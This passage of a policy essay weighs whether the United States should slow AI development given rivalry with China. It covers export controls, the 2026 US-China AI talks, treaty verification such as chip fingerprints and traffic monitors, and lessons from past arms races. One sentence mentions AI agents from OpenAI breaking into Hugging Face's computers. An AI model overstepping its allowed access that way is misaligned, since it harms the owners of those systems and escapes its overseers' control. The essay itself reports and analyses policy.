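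Alexander's essay shows that chip exports affect the American lead far more than safety rules do. The Institute for Progress projected that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, but only ten times as much if smuggling continued as usual. Selling advanced chips to China openly could have cut the advantage to about two to one. By the Institute's later figures, a threefold difference in compute is worth about five months. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that with a lead of six to nine months "every month counts", yet he pushed to loosen limits on Nvidia's foreign sales. If every month does count, chip sales are a much greater concern than disclosure laws.

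An American slowdown would also make export controls more necessary. American companies now buy nearly all the advanced chips they can get. If a cap made them buy fewer, Nvidia would look for other customers, and some of the chips could end up training Chinese models.

Critics say that export controls speed up the development of China's chip industry. *There Can Be No Winners in a US-China AI Arms Race* (Graylin and Triolo, 2025) argued that the controls had encouraged self-reliance and domestic innovation, and that the gap between the best models had effectively closed. Later tests have not supported the claim about models, but the claim about chips is stronger. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's system to Huawei's.

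Alexander replies that China would build its own chips anyway, because it does not want to depend on foreigners for something so important. Events in 2026 partly support him. When Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in January, Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off, to protect domestic chipmakers. But by then, years of export controls had given Beijing good reason to distrust American supply. The controls may well have made China more determined to build its own chips without yet making it much more able to. Alexander expects China's chip shortage to last until the 2030s. Controls could therefore protect the American lead during a slowdown of a year or two, but they are a poor way to protect it during a pause that lasts for decades.

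The other objection is that controls make an agreement harder to reach. China now describes bans on distillation as an unfair trade practice and proof that the United States wants technological hegemony, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. That resentment matters little if the aim is for the United States to slow down alone, but much more if the aim is a treaty.

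### When a month is worth more

These calculations all treat a month of progress as worth about the same whenever it happens. If AI systems were recursively improving themselves, losing a month could matter far more than losing one in 2023. Epoch AI expects that companies with more compute could use it to run more AI systems as researchers, so the capability gap could widen even if the compute gap did not.

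Suppose AI tripled the speed of American research for a year while China carried on at its normal speed. The American lead would grow from seven months of normal progress to 31. If the United States instead held its companies to normal speed for that year, its lead would still be seven months. It would have given up a chance to pull far ahead, which is an enormous loss if the goal is a decisive strategic advantage, but no loss if the goal is only to avoid falling behind China.

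The danger for that second person is that China speeds up during the slowdown. If Chinese research doubled in speed while American research slowed to half speed, the lead would shrink by a month and a half every month, and a seven-month lead would be gone in under five months. The need to copy American work would not hold China back at that point, because a company whose models can improve themselves can advance without a leader.

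Chinese companies might find this hard. They have far fewer chips to run AI systems that do research, and some Chinese researchers think self-improvement will need infrastructure that companies relying on distillation have not built. But ChinaTalk finds that China has gained most from following the United States, and come closest to catching up, in models that write software on their own, which are the models most likely to help build their successors.

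The United States could reduce the risk by reviewing a slowdown every few months and ending it if Chinese research began to accelerate. Chinese companies tend to release their models quickly, so American testers would have a fair chance of noticing the change. But if the acceleration were fast enough, or if a Chinese company kept its best model to itself, the testers could notice too late.

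## Whether China would slow down too

If China slowed down too, the United States could make time for safety work without giving up its lead. Supporters of racing reply that China would carry on regardless. This premise, Persistence, could hold even if China is not racing, because a country with no interest in superintelligence could keep improving its models at its usual speed and eventually pass a United States that had stopped. China's aims still matter because they affect what it would lose by joining a pause.

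### What China is aiming at

Chinese state policy concentrates on putting AI to use. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan, which targets a penetration rate for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The plan covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government, and sets no target date for AGI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI work should be strongly oriented towards applications, though he also wanted China to master advanced chips.

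The heads of the AI companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI, which he expected within his lifetime and possibly within two years. Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot to pursue AGI, and Z.ai's motto is about making machines think like humans. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went furthest in September 2025, when he called AGI a starting point and described a later stage in which AI improves itself and surpasses people.

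Specialists disagree about how much of this ambition the government shares, partly because a key term is hard to translate. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. William Hannas, a former CIA analyst now at Georgetown University, argues that China is seriously pursuing AGI, partly by routes that Americans neglect, such as AI modelled on the brain and AI that learns by acting in the physical world. The state backs an institute for general AI in Beijing, which gives his view some support. The institute's director, Zhu Songchun, has urged the government to give AGI the priority that Mao gave to nuclear weapons and satellites. But his appeal suggests that he did not think China already had a national programme on that scale.

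The public evidence therefore fits the view that the state mainly wants AI in factories, hospitals and offices, while companies also want AGI. The state's view matters more for a pause because the state can overrule the companies. In 2020 it halted the financial company Ant Group's share listing two days before trading was due to start, and since 2023 it has required developers to register their public chatbots with a regulator. A halt to training larger models would leave most of the AI Plus plan intact, at least for a few years.

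Beijing also has its own reasons to worry about AI. China's official AI safety framework has listed loss of control as a risk since 2024. That does not show how seriously Xi takes the risk, and he could change his mind about AGI if he thought the Americans were about to build it.

### How the slowdown proposals looked from Beijing

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would hamper efforts to govern AI. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes harsher reactions from commentators who think that Amodei and the officials who rejected his plan both want to contain China and preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that companies "all want others to slow down while they keep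 running" and predicted that none would really slow down.

Amodei's proposals are easy to read this way because he asks American companies to slow down and also asks Washington to tighten its controls on chips and distillation. Suppose American companies ran at half speed for a year while the controls cut China to a third of its usual speed. A seven-month American lead would grow to nine months. To Beijing, that looks like a plan to slow China more than America without China's agreement. An editorial in the Indian newspaper Mint also described the proposal as slowing down just enough to stay ahead of China, even though it called for democracies to lead in writing the rules.

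Amodei can reply that the controls make a slowdown feasible until China accepts limits of its own, and that his plan includes talks with China. The danger he describes would threaten China too. Ma's prediction has already failed in one case, since Anthropic delayed its next training run in November.

The reply would be more convincing if the United States said which controls it would lift in return for which Chinese limits. An embargo that continues regardless of what China does gives China no reason to slow down.

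China has an interest in describing the controls as the problem, because it wants the chips. After the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said on 16 November that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed circles, China News Service reported. Three days earlier, foreign minister Wang Yi had told American visitors that the two countries should expand dialogue on AI and resist treating everything as a security matter, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). In these remarks, both officials favoured cooperation in general, but neither offered to limit any Chinese training run.

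### The talks so far

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks produced little. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Under Trump, the two governments discussed AI again as part of trade negotiations. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led a round of talks in September 2026, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid, in-depth and constructive.

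When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The two versions of the announcement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese version calls it AI. The Greek site InfoCom noted that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information the two sides would share.

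Paul Triolo, a China consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that to fill those gaps, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents to tell each other about and find technical staff to run the channel. One likely reason to use it would be an AI agent from one country breaking into computers in the other, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's.

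Chinese negotiators seem to have wanted something similar. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published their reported aims in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. They hoped to agree on what counts as a major risk, then on which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if a side fails to do so. They also wanted other countries to have a say. The agenda Bessent set out in a speech on 10 November overlapped with this. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

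Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. The agreement goes beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control, in an account carried by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

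Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out. They would also have to define what counts as a major operation and how much human involvement is enough. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether an officer had weighed a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

Trump went a little further than Bessent. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and had agreed on some joint guardrails. But he ruled out anything that would destroy trillions of dollars of value, and repeated that whoever wins wins. Bessent argued that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition and that the United States must stay ahead.

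The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. Three days earlier, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the talks closer to pacing, because a required test can delay a release, though companies could keep training new models in the meantime.

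These talks are some evidence against the claim that export controls make diplomacy impossible. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on 16 November, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but the presidents still met three days later. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. Everything agreed so far requires little of either side. A limit on training would be much harder to agree on, and Trump's opposition to slowing down gives his officials little reason to propose one.

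### What earlier treaties could check

Opponents of a mutual pause often say that China would cheat. How easily it could cheat depends on what the treaty limits. The New Indian Express points out that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Countries could detect atmospheric tests from far away, but a small underground explosion was hard to tell from an earthquake without inspecting the site. The negotiators could not agree on inspections, as the Americans wanted at least seven a year and the Soviets would accept no more than three. The treaty largely ended the radioactive fallout from American and Soviet tests, but both countries kept developing new warheads through underground testing.

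SALT, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, produced a similar compromise in 1972. It froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, because each side could use satellites to count the other's silos and submarines. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The agreement did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry, and both sides added thousands of warheads over the following decade.

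Later negotiators found ways round this. Under SALT II, signed in 1979, if a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying several, so nobody had to look inside each one. By 1991 the two sides trusted each other enough, or needed the treaty enough, to let inspectors check warheads on site. Treaties have tended to begin with what each side could already see. But negotiators can choose a visible substitute for what they care about, and they can sometimes agree to let each other see more.

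### Counting chips and seeing what they do

Parts of frontier AI development are also easy to see. Large data centres hold thousands of advanced chips and use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph the buildings and their cooling equipment. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the most powerful systems will still need this much industrial capacity, because if DeepSeek can build a good model with few chips, it could build a much better one with many.

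This is a good argument if the aim is to stop either country from getting far ahead, but a weaker one if the aim is to stop anyone from building a model above some fixed level of danger. Suppose such a model needs 100,000 chips today and better methods halve that number every year. After three years it would need 12,500, which would be much easier to hide. The treaty would have to lower its limit each year, and inspectors would have to check more and more sites.

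Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and a data centre looks much the same from outside in either case. Reinforcement learning makes the two uses even harder to tell apart, because a model in training spends much of its time attempting tasks, as it would for a customer.

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed checking compliance with limits on AI training by having each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was working on. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that the fingerprints came from permitted training runs. Inspectors would also need a reliable record of who owned which chips, or a developer could train forbidden models on undeclared ones. Other researchers have proposed devices that monitor the traffic between chips,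 because chips usually exchange far more data when training a large model than when using one to answer questions.

No government has deployed such a system across its large data centres. The chips and monitoring devices would have to resist tampering by the company or government that owned the data centre, and keep the model secret from competitors. Both countries would also have to trust the equipment. That may be difficult for China, whose internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over alleged back doors in its chips. Americans would have similar doubts about a monitoring device made by Huawei. Developers may also learn to train models across several smaller sites, which would make the traffic between chips less revealing.

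A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be even harder to verify. Amodei suggests modelling one on SALT, but The New Indian Express objects that nobody can count a rate of self-improvement from anywhere. The rate is hard to measure even inside a company, as the wide range around METR's estimate for Anthropic shows. A treaty that capped the speed-up at 2 times would be unenforceable if inspectors could not tell 1.3 times from 3.

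As in SALT II, governments could limit something easier to check than a rate. One option is Amodei's proposed wait before a new model helps to build its successor, which has a start date and an end date. But inspectors would need access to internal records to see which models the researchers were using, and a company could keep an undeclared model. Governments could more easily limit the number of chips assigned to research, though that would not stop AI from finding more efficient methods.

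Verification does not have to be perfect. Suppose both countries agree to a pause while the United States is seven months ahead, and China secretly continues at half speed because it has to hide the work. If inspectors discover this after six months, China will have gained three months, and the United States will still be four months ahead. China would have no lead to protect it if the United States cheated, and it would fall further behind every month until it found out. Chinese negotiators therefore have at least as much reason to insist on inspections, although they may also fear what American inspectors would learn.

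Soviet cheating on the biological weapons ban, which had no inspections, shows that a signature alone is not enough. But an agreement could still be worth having if it exposed most violations within a few months and each side could resume development quickly.

### What the follower wants

Being behind gives China a reason to agree to a pause and a reason to cheat on it. A mutual pause would stop the gap from growing, which would appeal to China if it expected to fall further behind. But a pause would also keep China in second place, and a secret programme could let it take the lead. If American companies really had stopped, that programme could overtake them with fewer chips than it would need if they were still advancing.

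Goldstein and Salib argue that a close race makes a truce more attractive. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a nine-and-a-half-mile lead might reasonably run, but two runners on the starting line should agree to cancel the race. Similarly, they argue, neither country should want a roughly even chance of being permanently dominated. They propose that the two governments run a joint laboratory at the frontier of AI, so that both get the best systems at the same time.

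McGuire draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same small gap. He thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. The two views are compatible if China cares about whether the gap is growing or shrinking as well as its current size. A Chinese government would gain little from a pause if it expected to overtake the United States next year, but it should want one soon if it expected self-improving American AI to widen a seven-month gap to years.

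China faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. It denounced the 1963 test ban as a fraud designed to protect the existing powers' nuclear monopoly, and it tested its first bomb the following year. It continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980 and signed the comprehensive test ban in 1996, after it had built its own arsenal. This suggests that China will refuse to be shut out of a technology it considers essential. The comparison is imperfect, though, because China had no bomb in 1963 and now has AI models only months behind the best.

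SALT is a more encouraging precedent. The 1972 agreement allowed the Soviet Union roughly 2,350 missile launchers and the United States about 1,700. The Americans accepted the smaller number because they were ahead in warheads and bombers. China might likewise accept second place in language models if it remained ahead in robots and manufacturing. But many Americans resented the unequal numbers, and Congress demanded equality in the next agreement. Xi might not face that kind of pressure from a legislature, but he would still have to defend an agreement that left China behind in language models.

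Some Chinese developers are pessimistic about overtaking the Americans. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would do so within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. He said that American companies could devote huge amounts of compute to research, while Chinese ones used most of theirs to serve customers. If Chinese leaders share this view, they have reason to want a freeze and to demand chips in exchange for agreeing to one.

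Actions that make cheating harder would be better evidence that China would keep an agreement than speeches in favour of cooperation, which a country planning to cheat would also make. For example, China could declare how many advanced chips it has and where they are, require its companies to report dangerous incidents, or allow monitoring devices in a few large data centres in exchange for the same access in the United States. An offer to do these things before Washington lifted its chip controls would be especially persuasive. Signs that China planned to cheat would include undeclared data centres, a secret state project that recruited the leading researchers, or a sudden stop to publishing research and open-weight models just as talks began. Some of these signs could have innocent explanations, such as commercial secrecy, so inspectors would need to look for several together.

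China's chip purchases offer a little evidence about whether it would slow down too. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent on 20 November, these companies had ordered few H200s and were trying to build their own chips. Beijing had earlier told companies to hold off on buying them. China seems to be preparing for a long competition in which it does not depend on American suppliers. If it expected the next year or two to settle the competition, it would probably take every chip it could get. China might therefore accept a pause of a year or two, but it would be unlikely to stop building its chip industry during that time.

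## The same argument in earlier weapons programmes

Nobody yet knows whether China would join a pause or how much a lead in AI will be worth. Questions like these are easier to answer for older rivalries, because governments have since opened many of their files. American leaders heard versions of the race argument about the atomic bomb, long-range missiles, the hydrogen bomb and biological weapons, and rejected it only for biological weapons.

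### The atomic bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and refugee scientists feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. Two of them, Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein, warned President Roosevelt in August 1939. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. Compton had no intelligence about the German work. He assumed that German scientists knew as much as the Americans and might have started earlier.

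That same month, Germany decided against a crash programme. Its armaments minister and its physicists expected a bomb to take three to four years, too late to affect the war, and the country needed the labour and materials for other weapons. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, and Christian Ruhl tell this story in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. German physicists continued to study reactors on a small scale.

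The Allies learned only slowly that Germany was not close to building a bomb. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was making no real progress, since there was no sign of the factories a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely but would not rule one out while reports that Germany had enough raw material remained unexplained. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, Samuel Goudsmit, whose team was searching captured laboratories, determined in November 1944 that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Groves still seems to have had some doubts until the following spring.

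Persistence, the premise that the rival goes on regardless, was therefore false for most of the project, but the work continued. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left on Christmas Eve 1944, the only scientist to resign because Germany had no bomb. The intelligence chief there forbade him to tell his colleagues why. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a memoir he wrote 40 years later, explains why others stayed. Most often they were curious to see whether the theory worked. Some hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and others feared for their careers. Most scientists, he thought, were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

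Rotblat also recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. By the time Goudsmit reported, the project had other purposes, including a serious one in the war with Japan. Something similar could happen with AI. If American intelligence established that China had no interest in superintelligence, American companies would still need to satisfy investors and compete with one another.

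Belfield and Ruhl accept that the scientists were right to push for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. But they object to what followed, because the project brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner and gave Soviet spies something to steal. The race with Germany was imaginary, but it sped up the arms race with the Soviet Union. The Soviets had only a small programme during the war, then expanded it after Hiroshima and tested their own bomb in August 1949.

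### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Premier Nikita Khrushchev later boasted that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. American planners worried that a couple of hundred ICBMs could destroy most of their country's bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate.

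*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a declassified CIA history, compares the forecast that the intelligence agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had.

| | Actual launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
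| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Analysts saw the Soviet Union keep testing its first ICBM and reasonably assumed that it would deploy the missile widely. But the missile was enormous and could not stay fuelled for long, so Soviet leaders built only a few and waited for a smaller model.

Some CIA analysts were puzzled because Roland Inlow had calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody could find any sign of them. In the spring of 1960 a working group went through about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range. The Air Force thought the other agencies were missing the missiles, which was possible because American spy planes had never photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. But on this reasoning, a failure to find missiles could never count against the forecast.

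American satellites settled the question. The first successful one, in August 1960, photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 spy-plane flights had. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. In *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961), since published by the State Department, the agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to 10 to 25 launchers. They also forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, a range that included the true figure of 91. The Air Force expected about 250.

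Belfield and Ruhl quote Daniel Ellsberg, who was a RAND analyst at the time of the 1961 estimate, recalling that it put the Soviet force at exactly four missiles, against about 40 American ones. The declassified text does not support the figure of four, which CIA analysts worked out later. But even with 25 launchers, the Soviet Union was behind.

Several groups gained from the higher figures. Bird and Bird explain in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the armed services knew estimates of Soviet forces would affect their shares of the defence budget. In August 1960 the Air Force, which would operate the new American ICBMs, forecast 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, forecast 200, and the CIA's director chose 400. The agencies attached 36 dissenting footnotes to that estimate.

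According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, exaggerating the Soviet missile threat suited the Democrats who hoped to become president in 1960, and John F. Kennedy consistently misdescribed the trend. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, rejects the common excuse that nobody told Kennedy the truth until he took office. Eisenhower's officials had a motive to play the threat down, and senators suspected them of getting lower figures by estimating what the Soviet Union intended to build instead of what it could build.

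However, motives alone do not show which estimate is wrong. The Army and Navy had as much reason to estimate low as the Air Force had to estimate high, and they came closest to the truth, although their figure for 1963 was still more than double the real one. Officials can likewise avoid judging by motive alone when an AI company or a government agency announces how far behind China is.

The American build-up continued after the discovery, and Kennedy's government deployed about 1,000 new Minuteman missiles. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* quotes a secretly recorded conversation in which his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, called the gap a myth that had done great harm. In 1967 McNamara said publicly that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

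Yet the Soviet Union did eventually build the missiles. Later American estimates put its force at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964, according to the State Department, and about 1,500 by October 1972. Supporters of racing can say that the warning was early, while critics can say that the American build-up provoked the Soviet one. The 1961 estimate gives supporters some backing, because US intelligence agencies still judged that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. But the same agencies had just been badly wrong about Soviet intentions.

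### Biological weapons

The United States stopped making biological weapons while the Soviet Union carried on. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced them without waiting for Moscow, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to keep some as a deterrent. His advisers thought germs were too slow and unpredictable to be much use in battle, and that nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. They also feared that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a convention that banned biological weapons but did not provide for routine inspections.

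The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme. It hid much of the work in an organisation called Biopreparat, which supposedly made vaccines and medicines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the cause, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

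The Soviet Union therefore did persist with its weapons programme, and for most of two decades the United States did not know the extent of the cheating. The United States still lost nothing decisive. The Soviet Union never used the weapons against it and could hardly threaten anyone with weapons it denied having. The people known to have died because of the programme were Soviet citizens.

A supporter of racing could say that the United States was lucky, because in a major war the Soviet Union might have spread diseases that American doctors could not treat. But American biological weapons would not have helped treat those diseases, and Nixon kept both the defensive research and the nuclear deterrent. He could give up biological weapons because they added little to what he already had. This is less reassuring to someone who expects AI to disarm nuclear powers, because the United States would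 then have no other weapon to fall back on.

Soviet officials also had a race argument. Many of them assumed that the Americans had only pretended to stop developing biological weapons and were ahead in genetics, so they thought it too dangerous to comply with the Biological Weapons Convention. They were wrong to think the American programme had continued. Nixon had destroyed the American stockpile, but he could not prove it because there were no inspections.

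### The hydrogen bomb

The best historical case for racing is probably the hydrogen bomb, which can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the physicist Edward Teller and others wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. In October, a committee of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer unanimously advised against it. Most members thought the American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate even if the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb.

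President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead on 31 January 1950. He reportedly asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one, and when they said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice. The United States tested its first full hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller weapon that used some fusion in August 1953, then a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

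On the favourable reading, Truman was right about Persistence. Soviet physicists had begun work on a hydrogen bomb before he made his decision. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and pressed on. The American device of 1952 weighed more than 80 tons, and the United States did not test one that a plane could carry until March 1954, about 49 months after Truman's order. If the Americans had waited for the Soviet test of August 1953 and then needed another 49 months, they would have had a usable bomb in September 1957, almost two years after the Soviet Union.

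The physicist Herbert York, who had directed one of the American weapons laboratories, argued in 1976 that Truman could safely have waited to develop the hydrogen bomb. He thought that if the Soviet Union had built one first, the Americans would have caught up quickly. Oppenheimer's committee had opposed only the crash programme and wanted work on other nuclear weapons to continue, including bombs that used a little fusion to increase their power. In 1952 the United States tested an ordinary atomic bomb more than 30 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and by 1955 it had more than 2,000 nuclear weapons, about ten times as many as the Soviet Union. It is hard to see what Khrushchev could have done with a brief lead in hydrogen bombs against a country that could still destroy his cities.

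York's reading is more convincing about Prize, and the racers' about Persistence. Neither reading settles whether there was an alternative. Committee members Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build the weapon. A full-scale test would have been hard to hide, so each side could have resumed work if the other broke its word. Truman did not try this. Less than a month after he announced his decision, the Soviet government ordered its own programme to speed up.

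### Which premises failed

The strong form of Prize, that being first brings lasting dominance, fits these cases worst. The United States alone had atomic bombs for four years, during which the Soviet Union took control of eastern Europe and blockaded Berlin. The American lead in hydrogen bombs did not last either, and the Soviet Union gained little from its biological weapons. The atomic bombing of Japan is a partial exception, because it helped to end a war within days. A short lead can matter a great deal during a war against an enemy that cannot retaliate.

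The assumption about margin was also wrong for the German bomb and the missile gap, because the United States had far more time than it thought. The assumption that the rival would persist was completely wrong only for Germany. The Soviet Union did keep developing missiles, but much more slowly than the Americans feared.

History provides less evidence about Ranking, because nuclear war, the worst danger of racing, never happened. That could mean the danger was small or that the world was lucky. Belfield and Ruhl count the earlier arrival of ICBMs as a harm, because these missiles leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

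In 2022 they applied the same lesson to AI, comparing Washington's warnings of an "AI gap" with the missile gap and noting that the United States and its allies dominated chips, influential research and talent. They also cited the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who warns that a country could fake progress in AI to lure its rivals into a costly effort to match it. Only part of this argument still holds. The United States still leads, as it did in missiles, but anyone can download the best Chinese models and confirm that they are only months behind. On Persistence, the present rivalry looks more like the case of the hydrogen bomb than that of the German bomb. The German comparison fits better on the question of whether China has a crash programme to build superintelligence, because there is little public evidence of one.

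### Why four cases give no base rate

These cases are too few for a reliable estimate of how often a given premise fails. If somebody had picked four races at random and found that Persistence failed in two, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true failure rate would run from about 7 to 93 per cent. These cases also weren't picked at random. Belfield and Ruhl chose two famous races to warn readers about mistaken ones, and they say plainly that not all sprints for new weapons are mistaken.

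Intelligence agencies also underestimate threats, though these errors are less memorable. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the first Soviet test came the next month. Wohlstetter (1974), a strategist who had warned in the 1950s that American bombers were vulnerable, argued that the United States later underestimated Soviet missile and bomber deployments for much longer than it had expected a missile gap. American intelligence therefore looks alarmist or complacent depending on whether one counts only the late 1950s or only the decade after.

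The cases are not independent either, because the same few governments were involved in most of them and each programme gave the other side a reason to start the next. Whether an alarm counts as true or false also depends on which side and which date one considers. In the biological weapons race, the American alarm was true and the Soviet one was false. The missile gap was a false alarm in 1961 but would have been a fair warning about 1970.

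### False alarms and missed threats

Supporters of racing can accept that most alarms are false and still want to respond to all of them, because a needless weapons programme may do much less harm than letting a dangerous rival get ahead. Let F be the loss from racing against a rival that is not racing, and M the loss from failing to race against one that is. If racing fully prevents M, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of a real threat is above F / (F + M), which is just under 5 per cent if M is 20 times F. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 per cent of American GDP in 1944, and nearly everyone would have paid that to insure against a one-in-twenty chance that Hitler alone would have the bomb.

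This is a good argument when F is mainly money. But the false alarm over Germany also helped to start a nuclear arms race, which nobody could reverse once the mistake came to light. If M is only twice F, the threshold rises to 33 per cent. For AI, F includes whatever speed adds to the risk of losing control, so anyone who thinks that risk is large cannot treat a needless race as a small loss.

Better intelligence reduces both kinds of error. Within 13 months of the first successful satellite, the agencies had brought their estimate of Soviet missiles close to the truth, and the satellites cost far less than the missiles. But intelligence helps only if people are willing to act on it. Groves had the British assessment of the German programme for more than a year before he fully accepted it. Officials who say China is racing to build superintelligence could avoid his mistake by stating now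 what evidence would change their minds.

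## Whether the argument would justify speeding up gene editing

Nixon could give up biological weapons fairly easily because his advisers thought they were of little use. Gene editing is a harder test of the race argument, since it has valuable civilian uses and China is very good at it. If rivalry with China means the United States must not slow AI, it seems to rule out restraint in gene editing too. By that reasoning, American companies should start making gene-edited babies as soon as they can, in case Chinese companies do it first. Few people would accept that conclusion. Most scientists think it is too early even to try making such babies, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026).

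This objection is a reductio ad absurdum, which attacks an argument by showing that it would also justify something unacceptable. Supporters of the race argument can either accept that gene editing should be sped up too, or name a premise that is true of AI but false of gene editing. The second reply is more promising, but they would need to support that premise with evidence about AI, and "China won't pause" would no longer be enough.

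### Four kinds of research

Gene editing changes the DNA of a living cell at a chosen place, usually with a tool called CRISPR. Its best-established use is in treating a patient's own cells, such as blood or immune cells, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. In 2023 American regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease.

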